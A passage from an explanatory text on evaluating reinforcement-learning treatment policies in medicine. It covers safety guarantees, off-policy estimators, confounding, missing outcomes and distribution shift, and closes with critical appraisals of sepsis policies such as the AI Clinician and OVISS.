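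The 95% describes the procedure: if developers repeated it on many fresh datasets, at most 5% of the runs would return a policy that breaks the limit. This guarantee no longer holds if they keep testing new candidates on the same held-out patients until one passes. If they ran ten independent tests of unsafe candidates, each with a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass would be about 40%. Testing later versions of a policy raises the same problem.

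The guarantee also assumes that the held-out patients represent future ones. Any of the four kinds of shift can break the guarantee, but testing each group separately gives some protection. If groups A and B each meet the 4% limit, no change in their proportions can push the overall rate above 4%. This protection fails if patients within a group start to respond differently, or if a new group arrives.

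### Planning for the worst model in a set

Robust methods replace the single model of patients with a set $\mathcal{U}$ of plausible models, and require the limit to hold under all of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J_P(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J_{C,P}(\pi) \le d.$$

In a simplified example, a patient's glucose is 220 mg/dL. One unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL on average, so 2.5 units would be expected to bring it to 120. In a very sensitive patient, one unit might lower it by 70, and the same dose would bring glucose down to 45. A robust rule that covers effects from 20 to 70 mg/dL per unit and must keep glucose at 80 or above can give at most 2 units. At that dose, glucose falls to 80 in the very sensitive patient and 140 in the average patient, but only to 180 in the least sensitive.

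The guarantee assumes that every future patient's response lies in the chosen set. A response shift within the set cannot break it, and neither can a change in how many patients follow each model, provided the set also covers their starting conditions. But a patient outside the set, whose glucose falls by 90 per unit, would end at 40 after the same 2 units. Widening the set to include that patient would mean smaller doses for everyone else. A practice shift that changes what a recorded measurement means may fall outside any set of physiological models.

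### Training for groups or individuals

If patients respond differently, developers could train a separate policy for each group or even each person. Wang and colleagues compared these options in *MedGym*, which they built from intensive-care records of patients with sepsis. They fitted 770 simulators, one per patient, each combining simplified equations for organ function with a neural network that learned the remaining differences. They held out 70 patients for testing. The policies controlled oxygen, vasopressors and fluids through 20 decisions over 96 hours. The researchers measured safety as the share of time with lactate below 4.0 mmol/L.

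The table gives results for a trust-region algorithm that made decisions every 4.8 hours. The organ-failure scores are for training with the Lagrangian limit.

| Training patients | Final organ-failure score | Safe time, trained with limit | Safe time, trained without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test patient's own simulator | 5.63 | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| 10 similar patients | 6.61 | 91.5% | 92.2% |
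| 100 patients | 7.34 | 89.2% | 91.2% |

Closer matching improved treatment. The group policy had a lower final score than the population policy in 71% of test patients. But the limit clearly improved safety only when the training and test simulators were the same. With a second algorithm, the limit added about 7 percentage points of safe time for individual policies and about 1 point or less for the others. Safe time varied widely between patients, and the researchers trained each policy only once, so the small differences could be due to chance. The training cost was also based on three danger signs at decision times, while the test used only lactate, measured throughout.

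The individual policies show what might be possible with perfect knowledge, because each simulator learned from the patient's whole record, which a doctor does not have when treatment begins. Assigning a patient to a group of similar responders required the same information, so the group method is not yet usable either. Training on groups did not always help in the offline tests. With CQL, the group policy's final score was 7.57, worse than the population policy's 6.98.

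In *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Marrero (2026) grouped patients by information available at the start, such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol. They simulated blood-pressure treatment for US adults aged 50 to 54 in three cardiovascular risk groups, and trained each patient's policy towards the outcomes of the best-performing patient in the same group. For the worst-off patient in the high-risk group, predicted quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health) rose from 17.06 to 19.37, while the best-off patient stayed at 19.78. Because the method also moves predicted outcomes directly towards the best performer's, closer predictions alone do not prove better health. The method also does not limit harm, and a patient may do worse than others in the group for reasons that no treatment can change.

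### Safety between decisions

A policy that meets its safety limit at every decision can still let a patient deteriorate between decisions. Members of the *MedGym* team address this in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026). Their policy chooses both a treatment and the time until the next decision, with at most $K$ decisions. At each decision, the patient must be far enough inside the safe region to allow for the worst expected drift before the next decision, so a shorter wait needs a smaller margin. For example, if lactate must stay below 8.5 mmol/L and could rise by up to 1.2 before the next decision, it must be below 7.3 now.

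They prove that this can keep the whole course of treatment safe with a chosen probability. In each interval, the patient may lack the required margin, or an unexpected disturbance may exceed the allowance for drift. If each of these has a probability of at most $\delta/(2K)$, the total risk over $K$ intervals is at most $\delta$. For a total risk of 5% over eight decisions, each probability can be at most 0.31%. A further result covers learning from past records, which are weighted to resemble treatment under the new policy and must then pass by an extra margin that allows for sampling error.

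The main experiment simulated one sepsis patient over eight decisions. The researchers ran each policy 500 times and counted a run as safe if lactate stayed at or below 8.5 mmol/L after the first 20 hours.

| Training algorithm | Safety limit in training | Safe runs, policy chooses timing | Safe runs, equal intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | yes | 100% | 0.6% |
| Projection-based CPO | yes | 99.6% | 4.6% |
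| Trust region only | no | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| Soft actor-critic | no | 25.8% | 0% |

In this patient, safety depended on both training with a limit and letting the policy choose its timing. With equal intervals, even CPO almost always failed, perhaps because no treatment on that schedule could meet the limit. With CPO, the organ-failure score improved modestly, from 8.15 to 7.85.

The 100% figure is weaker evidence than the theorem might suggest. The experiment used a constant margin, whereas the margin in the proof varies with the patient's state and the length of the wait. The lactate limit was also permissive, since Wang and colleagues note that values above 4 mmol/L carry a significantly higher risk of death. In *MedGym*, with 70 test patients and the stricter threshold of 4, letting the policy choose its timing did not reliably improve safety. Safe time fell from 97.5% to 96.0% for individual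 policies trained with the limit and from 91.5% to 88.4% for group policies. Those policies had no margin for drift between decisions, so the comparison does not refute the method, but nobody has yet shown that its near-perfect result extends to a varied population. The proof also assumes that future patients' states drift no faster than the chosen bound. A response shift that makes lactate rise faster could use up the margin before the next decision.

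## Estimating a policy's effects from past patient records

The held-out test in the last section was simple because developers could observe patients under the candidate policy. Usually they can't, because letting an untested policy choose real doses is the risk they want to avoid. But they do have records of patients whom clinicians treated using their own judgment, and off-policy evaluation uses those records to estimate how much reward or harm the candidate policy would have produced.

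### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives each past patient a weight: the probability of that patient's course of treatment under the new policy, divided by its probability under the clinicians' behaviour policy. If $b(a \mid s)$ is the clinicians' probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$, the weight is

$$w = \frac{p(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)}{p(s_0)\prod_t b(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

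The starting and transition probabilities cancel, so developers don't need a model of how patients respond to treatment. They do need the clinicians' action probabilities, which in practice they have to estimate from the records. The estimate for the new policy is the average of $w_i G_i$ over all patients, where $G_i$ is patient $i$'s total reward or total cost.

Suppose a policy always picks one action in each state, and clinicians picked that action 20% of the time at each of five steps. The chance that they picked it all five times is $0.2^5 = 0.00032$, or about 3 in 10,000 episodes. Each matching patient gets a weight of $5^5 = 3{,}125$ and everyone else gets zero. With 10,000 records and three matches, the estimated rate of serious hypoglycaemia is 31% if one of the three patients had it and 0% if none did. The method is right on average over many datasets, but this dataset can't show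 whether the policy meets a 4% limit.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) found this problem in real sepsis records. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight under a learned policy. These patients stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients, because a shorter stay involves fewer treatment decisions that could differ from the policy's. Even a policy that always made the clinicians' most common choice matched only 167 patients. One estimator ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others, because the only patients who matched it were those well enough to need neither.

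Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe two standard refinements. Step-wise importance sampling weights each step's reward only by the choices made up to that step. This helps with insulin, where every step has a glucose reading: in the example, 20% of patients still count towards the first step. It doesn't help when the only reward is survival at the end. Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

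$$\hat{J}_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Take three patients with weights of 10, 1 and 1, and suppose only the first came to harm. Ordinary importance sampling gives a harm rate of 10/3, or 333%. The weighted version gives 10/12, or 83%, which is at least a possible rate. It also varies less between datasets, at the price of some bias in small samples. But the answer still depends almost entirely on one patient, and the effective sample size measures how serious that is:

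$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{12^2}{10^2+1^2+1^2} = \frac{144}{102} \approx 1.4.$$

These three patients carry about as much information as 1.4 equally weighted patients. Effective sample sizes can be just as low in practice. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) reports an effective sample size of 1.9 from 500 patients, even after extreme ratios were capped at each step. The cap changed 47% of the ratios, and capped weights no longer exactly represent the policy being tested.

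### Fitted Q-evaluation

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced fitted Q-evaluation partly to check whether a policy learned from records meets its limits. It estimates $Q(s,a)$ as defined earlier, but for cost instead of reward:

1. Start with any guess for $Q$.
2. For every recorded step, add the cost that followed to the predicted cost of the policy's own choice in the next state, giving the target $y = c + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$.
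3. Fit a new $Q$ by regression, so that it predicts these targets from the recorded states and actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then average $Q(s_0, \pi(s_0))$ over the patients' starting states.

Suppose a patient has no low glucose in the morning and reaches 100 mg/dL at noon. The nurse gives no insulin, but the policy would have given 4 units. If the risk of a low after that dose is 20% under the current $Q$, the target for the morning step is $0 + 0.20$ (with $\gamma = 1$), whatever happened to this patient in the afternoon. Every record therefore contributes, even if the patient's treatment didn't match the policy all day.

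The 20% figure is the weak point. If clinicians hardly ever gave 4 units at 100 mg/dL, it is an extrapolation, and the result may look stable but still be wrong.

Fitted Q-evaluation is still safer than relying on the value a learning algorithm assigns to its own policy. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, compared the two on a Korean stroke registry. Across about 450 training runs, the algorithms' own values implied improvements 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

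### Doubly robust estimation

A doubly robust estimator starts with a model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct its errors. For a single decision, each patient contributes

$$\hat{V}(s) + \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{b(a \mid s)}\big(r - \hat{R}(s,a)\big),$$

where $\hat{V}(s)$ is the model's prediction for the policy's choice, $\hat{R}(s,a)$ is its prediction for the treatment the patient received, and $r$ is what happened. Over several steps, Jiang and Li apply the same correction backwards from the last decision.

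Suppose clinicians gave the policy's dose to 200 of 1,000 similar patients, so each of the 200 has a weight of 5. The model predicts that 3% of patients would come to harm on that dose, or 6 of the 200, but 10 did. The correction is $5 \times (10-6)/1000 = 2\%$, which raises the estimate to 5%. If the model had been right, the corrections would have averaged about zero, and the estimate would have depended less on which patients happened to receive the policy's dose.

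The doubly robust estimator is unbiased when the action probabilities are known, even if the model is poor. When the probabilities are estimated, it approaches the right answer in large samples if either the probabilities or the model is correct. In hospital records both may be wrong, and large weights magnify the model's errors. Gottesman and colleagues found that a weighted doubly robust estimate favoured their learned sepsis policy, but the apparent advantage disappeared under weighted importance sampling, which uses no model. Their model overestimated survival so much that its own estimate implied no deaths.

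All these methods need records that played no part in choosing the policy, because a policy can fit chance patterns in its training data, which makes its estimated effects too optimistic. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) shows that this bias remains when the data are split only for the supporting models and the policy is still trained on every record.

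### Checking for poor overlap

Overlap is the extent to which clinicians gave the treatments that the new policy recommends. Rhee proposes relying on importance sampling only when the effective sample size is at least 10% of the patients. In the stroke registry, it was 0.21%, or about 94 of 44,894 patients. The absolute number also matters, because even if none of 94 equally weighted patients came to harm, the data would rule out only harm rates above about 3%. Zhao recommends also checking overlap within clinically important states, since millions of records can contain almost no evidence about a rare action in a rare state.

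Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) show in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* that a policy's estimated survival rate can depend heavily on assumptions about treatments clinicians rarely used. They examined ICU-Sepsis, a simulated benchmark built from intensive-care records, with 713 patient states and 25 possible treatments. Clinicians had used only about one in eight of the state-treatment combinations more than 20 times, so the outcomes of the rest have to be assumed. By default, the benchmark assumes that a rarely used treatment works like the average of the well-recorded ones in the same state. A policy that picks treatments at random then has a survival rate of 78%, the same as the clinicians. If rarely used treatments are instead assumed to lead to death, survival falls to 1% for the random policy and 42% for the clinicians.

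Alif and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a range. The lower bound assumes that every patient given a rarely used treatment dies, and the upper bound assumes that every such patient survives. One policy clearly beats another only if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. Only 6.6% of the comparisons affected by rarely used treatments passed this test. The proportion rose to 46.3% when the researchers assumed that these treatments are no better than the average of the usual ones, but this assumption cannot be confirmed from the records. The range also ignores sampling error in the estimated effects of well-recorded treatments. When the researchers had to estimate these effects in simulators with known answers, about one in ten apparently certain comparisons was wrong.

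### Checking for unmeasured confounding

Confounding arises when something influences both the treatment and the outcome, and it is unmeasured when the data leave that thing out. Suppose nurses avoid a large insulin dose for patients who are eating poorly but don't record how much patients eat. The dose causes serious hypoglycaemia in 2% of patients who eat well and 20% of those who eat poorly. In the records, 95% of the large doses went to patients who were eating well, so the observed rate is

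$$0.95 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 2.9\%.$$

The policy has no information about who is eating, so it gives the dose to everyone. If 30% of patients eat poorly, and the rate is 20% among them and 2% among the rest, the true overall rate is $0.7 \times 2\% + 0.3 \times 20\% = 7.4\%$. Importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation and doubly robust estimation would all converge to 2.9%, which is within a 4% limit. More records would narrow the confidence interval around that estimate without correcting the error.

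Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can verify that the data include every confounder. Clinicians can list what they look at before choosing a dose, and developers can check whether the data contain each item. Developers can then use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example, the policy breaks the limit once more than 11% of patients eat poorly, and a ward nurse could say whether that is likely. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a general version, in which the analyst sets a bound on the unrecorded influence and calculates the range of possible policy values. If the range is wide, the developers need better data before they can trust the estimate.

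The E-value, a common sensitivity check, measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. Rhee's registry study shows that a high E-value can be falsely reassuring. A policy for choosing clot-preventing drugs appeared to improve on doctors' choices by 0.0101 on the reward scale (p = 0.0002), with an approximate E-value of 18. But the reward depended mainly on disability after three months, which partly reflects the initial severity of the stroke. When Rhee subtracted the disability and early deterioration predicted from patients' condition before treatment, the improvement fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29). The subtraction may have removed up to about 27% of any real benefit, but the effect would still be small if it had. Severity was in the records, so a check for unrecorded factors could not have detected this problem.

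### Checking for missing outcomes

Many records end early or lack an outcome. If the chance of missing data depends only on recorded information, statisticians call the missingness ignorable. If that chance also depends on the missing values themselves, the missingness is nonignorable and can bias the estimate of the policy's effects.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, found that about 72% of patients in a sepsis dataset lacked a complete 48-hour course, mostly because they left intensive care early. Patients usually leave because they are improving, so the remaining records make any policy look worse than it is. They propose dividing each observed step's contribution by the estimated probability that the patient would still be there, so a patient with a 25% chance of staying counts four times.

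To test this, they took 4,490 complete courses and deleted data using a rule they wrote. The clinicians' policy scored 1.08 on the complete data, 0.50 on the remaining data without the correction and 0.99 with it, but the 95% interval for the corrected estimate ran from about 0 to 2. In a separate simulation, uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value 90% of the time with 500 patients and 82% with 1,000. The rate fell because the larger sample narrowed the interval around a biased estimate.

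The correction relies on a variable that is linked to the missing outcome but has no further link to dropping out once the patient's current treatment and next condition are known. Wang and colleagues used the previous score on a consciousness scale. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) uses the patient's next recorded state instead, which suits cases where a patient skips a quality-of-life questionnaire but still has blood tests. When Wei and colleagues hid between 20% and 80% of the rewards for 13,943 sepsis patients, their estimates stayed close to those from the full data. An unrecorded factor that affects both the next state and whether staff record the outcome could still bias the estimates.

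Analysts can't tell from the records why follow-up data are missing, but they can usefully calculate how common an outcome would have to be among the missing patients to change the conclusion. Ignoring weights, suppose 700 of 1,000 patients have follow-up data and 21 of them, or 3%, had serious hypoglycaemia. The overall rate exceeds the 4% limit if more than 19 of the 300 missing patients, or 6.3%, also had it. If clinicians consider that plausible, analysts can't conclude from the records that the policy meets the limit.

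### Last year's records and next year's patients

Even a perfect estimate from last year's records describes how the policy would have performed last year. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, define the quantity that matters for a single decision at a future time $t'$:

$$V_{t'}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(s \mid t'),\ a \sim \pi}\big[q(s,a,t')\big].$$

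Here $p(s \mid t')$ is the mix of patients at time $t'$, and $q(s,a,t')$ is the expected reward from treating them. Last year's records contain no samples of either.

Developers can correct for a case-mix shift by reweighting the records, if they know the new mix. In the earlier hospital example, reweighting so that group B makes up 30% of patient-days raises the estimated rate of low glucose from 3% to 5%. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026) warns that reweighting requires reliable information about the new population, and that extreme weights can again dominate the result. Reweighting also doesn't correct for a response shift or a new standard of care.

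One way to use patterns over time is to estimate the policy's value in each past period and extend the trend. Shimizu and colleagues instead give extra weight to past periods that resemble the target date, such as previous winters when the target is next winter. Their method outperformed trend-fitting on synthetic data and on records from a recommendation system, but they did not test it on patient data. It may suit infections that return each winter, but past records contain no comparable period for a new drug or guideline. Shifts caused by the policy itself are even harder to account for. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) addresses cases where performance depends on past actions, such as when heavy use of an antibiotic breeds resistance. Records from a hospital that rarely used the antibiotic would not show how quickly it stops working under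 a policy that uses it often.

### Splitting by time and by hospital

A random split puts patients from the same months and hospitals into both the training and test data, so both sets share guidelines, laboratory methods and recording habits. A temporal split trains on earlier patients and tests on later ones. *Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs* (2026) compared the two for models that predict when a child can switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who switches above one who doesn't. One neural network scored 0.84 with a random split and 0.74 when the test set was the latest 20% of patients. The models' ranking also changed with the split, and a decision-tree method moved from fifth of six to second. These were prediction models, so the drop may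 be a different size for treatment policies.

Altered dates in patient records can make a temporal split difficult. *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* (2026) explains that the public intensive-care database MIMIC-IV shifts each patient's dates by a random amount to protect privacy. Sorting by the published dates therefore mixes past and future patients, so researchers have to rebuild an approximate order by year.

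Holding out a whole hospital tests whether a policy depends on local practice. It also exposes the problem with calculating importance weights from pooled data. If one hospital chooses a treatment 20% of the time and another 5%, the correct one-step weights for a policy that always chooses it are 5 and 20, so a pooled estimate of clinicians' habits would be wrong for both. Differences between hospitals can also mislead. Across the 20 hospitals in Rhee's study, the policy's apparent advantage was larger where doctors agreed with it less (a correlation of −0.50), but the correlation fell to about zero once Rhee removed baseline severity from the reward.

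Good results on either split don't guarantee that the policy will perform well next year. A temporal split tests the policy only on changes that have already happened. Splitting the records also makes each test set smaller, so it contains fewer patients who received the treatment the policy would have chosen.

### From records to patients

Zhao's evidence ladder divides the work into six stages but sets no numerical pass marks, so the conditions below combine its recommendations with the checks already described.

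| Stage | Question | What would justify moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | Do the states, actions and reward fit the clinical decision? | Clinicians accept them and the hard limits, and small changes to the reward don't produce a very different policy |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Clinicians often gave the proposed treatments in the states that matter, and neither confounding nor missing data could plausibly reverse the result |
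| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | At least two kinds of estimator agree on unused records, and the upper bound on harm is below the limit |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | The limits hold for each patient group, hospital and period, and under realistic changes in response and practice |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help in real care? | A controlled study finds benefit and acceptable harm, counting cases where clinicians overrode the policy |
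| Monitoring | Does the benefit last? | The policy stays in use only while it keeps meeting its limits, and a material shift triggers review, withdrawal or a new study |

Agreement between estimators is a weak reason to start testing a policy on people, because the estimators all rely on the same records and can share the same confounding. Disagreement is a stronger reason to stop, and Zhao argues that researchers should report it as a result instead of choosing the most favourable estimate. The evidence required also depends on how easily clinicians can reverse a mistake, so researchers can cautiously test walking prompts on people much sooner than insulin doses.

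According to Zhao, most published treatment policies have reached only the retrospective stages of evaluation. Better estimators alone can't move them past those stages, because past records don't show how clinicians will respond to a policy's recommendations. If clinicians reject half of its doses, or accept dangerous ones because they trust the software, the treatment patients receive will follow a policy that nobody has evaluated. Prospective studies therefore often run the policy silently alongside normal care first, then show clinicians its advice under close supervision.

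## Judging the sepsis policies

### The AI Clinician and its critics

Most sepsis policies follow the design of the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published in 2018. They trained it on about 17,000 admissions in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, and tested it on about 79,000 admissions to other US hospitals. They summarised each patient's condition every four hours and used a clustering algorithm to sort similar summaries into 750 groups, each of which served as one state.

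The 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose gave 18,750 possible pairs of state and treatment. The researchers counted what followed each pair in the records, then calculated which treatment in each state had the highest expected reward, with 100 points for survival and −100 for death. They repeated this with 500 different clusterings and kept the policy with the highest cautious estimate of expected reward on held-out patients.

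They reported that the policy's estimated value was reliably higher than the clinicians', and that deaths in the test hospitals were lowest among patients whose doses matched the policy's advice. The policy generally advised less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave.

Low mortality among patients whose treatment matched the policy's recommendations is weak evidence that the policy works, because those patients may have been less ill. The estimate of the policy's value came from importance sampling. Gottesman and colleagues had found in similar records that this method can even favour a policy of never treating anyone.

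Other critics objected to the four-hour windows. Jeter and colleagues argued in 2019 that such windows can miss rapid changes in a patient's condition, and Lu and colleagues found in 2021 that one-hour windows produced a substantially different policy (both cited in Sun and Tang, 2025, *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*). The usual design records only the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in each window, so it does not distinguish a patient who needed a high dose for ten minutes from one who needed it for four hours.

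The developers answered in 2019 with a longer technical account of their methods. Some of them later worked on the safety penalties described earlier, which targeted specific dangerous recommendations. Both responses relied on past records, so neither could show whether patients would do better under the policy.

Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, tested whether knowing what clinicians did helps to predict how a patient's sepsis will change. In preliminary results, it made no significant difference. They suspect the records contain too little variety in treatments and outcomes. Another possibility is that sicker patients receive more of a drug, so its benefit and their worse outlook cancel out in the data. Either way, a policy trained on those records has little reliable information about which dose is better.

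In *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022) reported a higher recovery rate than clinicians achieved. The "superhuman" rate was an estimate from existing patient records, and no patient received the treatment the policy recommended.

### OVISS and the decision to start vasopressin

The largest recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), covers only when to start vasopressin in septic shock, the severe form of sepsis in which blood pressure stays dangerously low. Doctors usually give norepinephrine as the first vasopressor and can add vasopressin as a second, but trials give little guidance on when to do so. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin.

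The policy was trained on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, with 628 from the same hospitals held out, and tested on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. It used baseline facts such as age and 14 measurements updated hourly, for up to 120 hours after shock began. It could only start vasopressin or wait, and did not choose a dose or decide when to stop the drug.

In the external hospitals, the policy advised vasopressin for 87% of patients, while clinicians gave it to 31%. The policy also advised starting vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose (a median of 0.20 µg/kg/min, compared with 0.37 for clinicians) and when patients had less organ failure. The table compares the three external databases. eICU covers many US hospitals, and UPMC is a hospital system in Pennsylvania.

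| Database | Patients | Clinicians started vasopressin | Policy advised it | Norepinephrine dose when clinicians started | Norepinephrine dose when policy advised starting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV (Boston) | 3,056 | 47% | 87% | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| eICU | 910 | 20% | 89% | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| UPMC | 6,251 | 24% | 87% | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Clinicians' habits differed considerably between these databases, but the policy recommended vasopressin for nearly nine in ten patients in all of them. That consistency is encouraging if early vasopressin helps most patients, but if it doesn't, the policy would make the same mistake in every hospital.

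Using weighted importance sampling, Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated that the policy earned 31 more reward points than the clinicians (95% interval 15 to 52). But in the 628 held-out patients from the training hospitals, the difference was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129, so the data from those patients alone do not establish an improvement.

They then compared deaths according to whether clinicians' actions matched the policy's advice in each hour. To balance the groups, they gave more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their recorded condition. The odds of dying in hospital were lower when care matched the advice (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). In a group with a 41% risk of death, about the average in the external hospitals, that ratio would correspond to a risk of about 36%. Patients whose care matched the advice also had much lower odds of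 needing a kidney machine (odds ratio 0.47), but their use of mechanical ventilation did not differ.

### Confounding in the OVISS result

The odds ratio compares patients whom doctors chose to treat differently. In a randomised trial, chance would decide who received treatment under the policy, so unrecorded differences between the groups would tend to balance out. The OVISS weights can balance only what the records contain, and they leave out the source of the infection and how soon doctors controlled it, for instance by draining an abscess. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, note that the choice of early antibiotics and the results of bacterial cultures are also missing. A team that controls an infection quickly may also start vasopressin promptly, and the patient's survival would then count in the policy's favour. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves mention that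 early vasopressin may reflect closer monitoring.

They reported an E-value of 1.46. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, the usual calculation first converts the odds ratio to an approximate risk ratio by taking its square root. Here that gives 0.9, or 1.11 when inverted, and the E-value is

$$1.11 + \sqrt{1.11 \times (1.11 - 1)} \approx 1.46.$$

An unrecorded factor could therefore explain the whole result if it made both matching care and survival about 46% more likely. For 0.91, the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect, the same calculation gives about 27%, so a factor of that strength could make the result statistically inconclusive. Prompt control of an infection could plausibly have effects of that size.

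Two falsification tests looked for associations that should not exist. One checked whether care that matched the policy predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). The other replaced the policy with a rule to start vasopressin two hours after shock began (1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). Neither found a significant association, which makes some errors in the analysis less likely. But the first test could hardly detect the main worry, because an uncontrolled infection raises the risk of death in odd and even hours alike.

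Other checks weakened the result. When the researchers adjusted for differences between hospitals and intensive-care units at UPMC, the odds ratio was 0.87 and its interval reached 1.01. When they reduced the weight on distant rewards by changing $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio was 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. The association was also no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward equal weight. None of these changes alters how vasopressin works, so a robust benefit should have persisted in more of these checks.

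Overlap between the policy and clinical practice was also limited. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the policy advised it, only 338 (14%) started it in the hour the policy recommended. *OVISS*, an appraisal on The Bottom Line, a website that reviews intensive-care research, notes that the researchers capped extreme weights and raises the question of how many weights the cap changed, because each change adds some bias.

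### The OVISS reward and comparisons

The Bottom Line also lists the points used in training. Each hour of survival earned 1 point, a fall in the organ-failure score over the next six hours earned 3, and improvements in lactate, blood pressure or norepinephrine dose earned 1 each. Death subtracted 20 points. Ignoring the other rewards and the discount, a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours earns 24 points, the same as a patient who dies after 44 hours ($44 - 20 = 24$).

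Murray and colleagues make the related criticism that the small rewards can accumulate until they outweigh the penalty for death. They recommend repeating the analysis with a reward in which the penalty for death always outweighs the others. The equal-weight test instead made death count for less, so it can't show whether the advice would change under the reward they recommend.

The policy did better than three simple rules, including one that started vasopressin once norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 µg/kg/min. But Murray and colleagues argue that these rules start treatment too late to be a fair comparison. They suggest thresholds closer to current practice, including a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 µg/kg/min or a lactate level above 2 mmol/L. If the 0.25 threshold did as well as the policy, hospitals could use that threshold without the software.

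Earlier trials are another reason for caution. Murray and colleagues cite pooled trial results showing a risk ratio for death of 0.95 with vasopressin-type drugs, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. That ratio would lower a 41% risk of death to about 39%, a much smaller improvement than OVISS implies. The trials did not test the OVISS rule, so better timing could explain part of the gap. In one large trial, patients with less severe shock appeared to benefit more, but the evidence that the benefit differed by severity was weak (p = 0.10).

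OVISS also set no limit on harm from vasopressin. The drug can reduce blood flow to the fingers and gut, and the policy would have given it to nearly three times as many patients. The study reported deaths, ventilation and kidney support as outcomes. Even with convincing evidence that the policy reduced deaths, doctors would still need to know how often the extra treatment caused injury.

The Bottom Line is more favourable overall. It says the result supports earlier vasopressin and welcomes a real-world evaluation in which a human checks each decision. That is a reasonable case for running a trial, but it does not justify giving vasopressin to most patients now. Kalimouttou and colleagues also call for randomised trials before bedside use.

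### Moving a policy to other hospitals

OVISS tested its policy on other American patients. In an earlier study, published in 2021, a Dutch team trained a fluid and vasopressor policy on the American MIMIC records and applied it to an Amsterdam intensive-care database. The patients and the doctors' treatment habits differed markedly between the two databases, but the policy scored better than the doctors on both in off-policy evaluation. It again recommended more vasopressor and less fluid.

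The estimate transferred successfully to Amsterdam, but the evaluation there still depended on patients whom Dutch doctors had treated, and confounding by severity could have favoured the policy in both countries. If doctors everywhere give the most fluid to the sickest patients, a policy that advises less fluid may look good wherever it is tested. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (Roggeveen, Hassouni and colleagues, 2024), written by members of the team, described bedside use of such policies as "still far from reality". It proposed a further evaluation method, cross off-policy evaluation, to help identify policies that generalise.

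Moving a policy from intensive care to the emergency department is harder, and Nauka and colleagues reported difficulties when they studied the AI Clinician there in 2025. Emergency patients are at an earlier stage of illness, and doctors have had less time to order tests. A policy built on clusters needs a value for every input before it can assign a patient to a state. If the software fills a missing lactate result with the intensive-care average, an untested patient resembles a moderately ill intensive-care patient and may receive that patient's dose. Emergency doctors also often give fluid quickly while they look for the cause of low blood pressure, so the same recorded volume can mean something different in the two settings.

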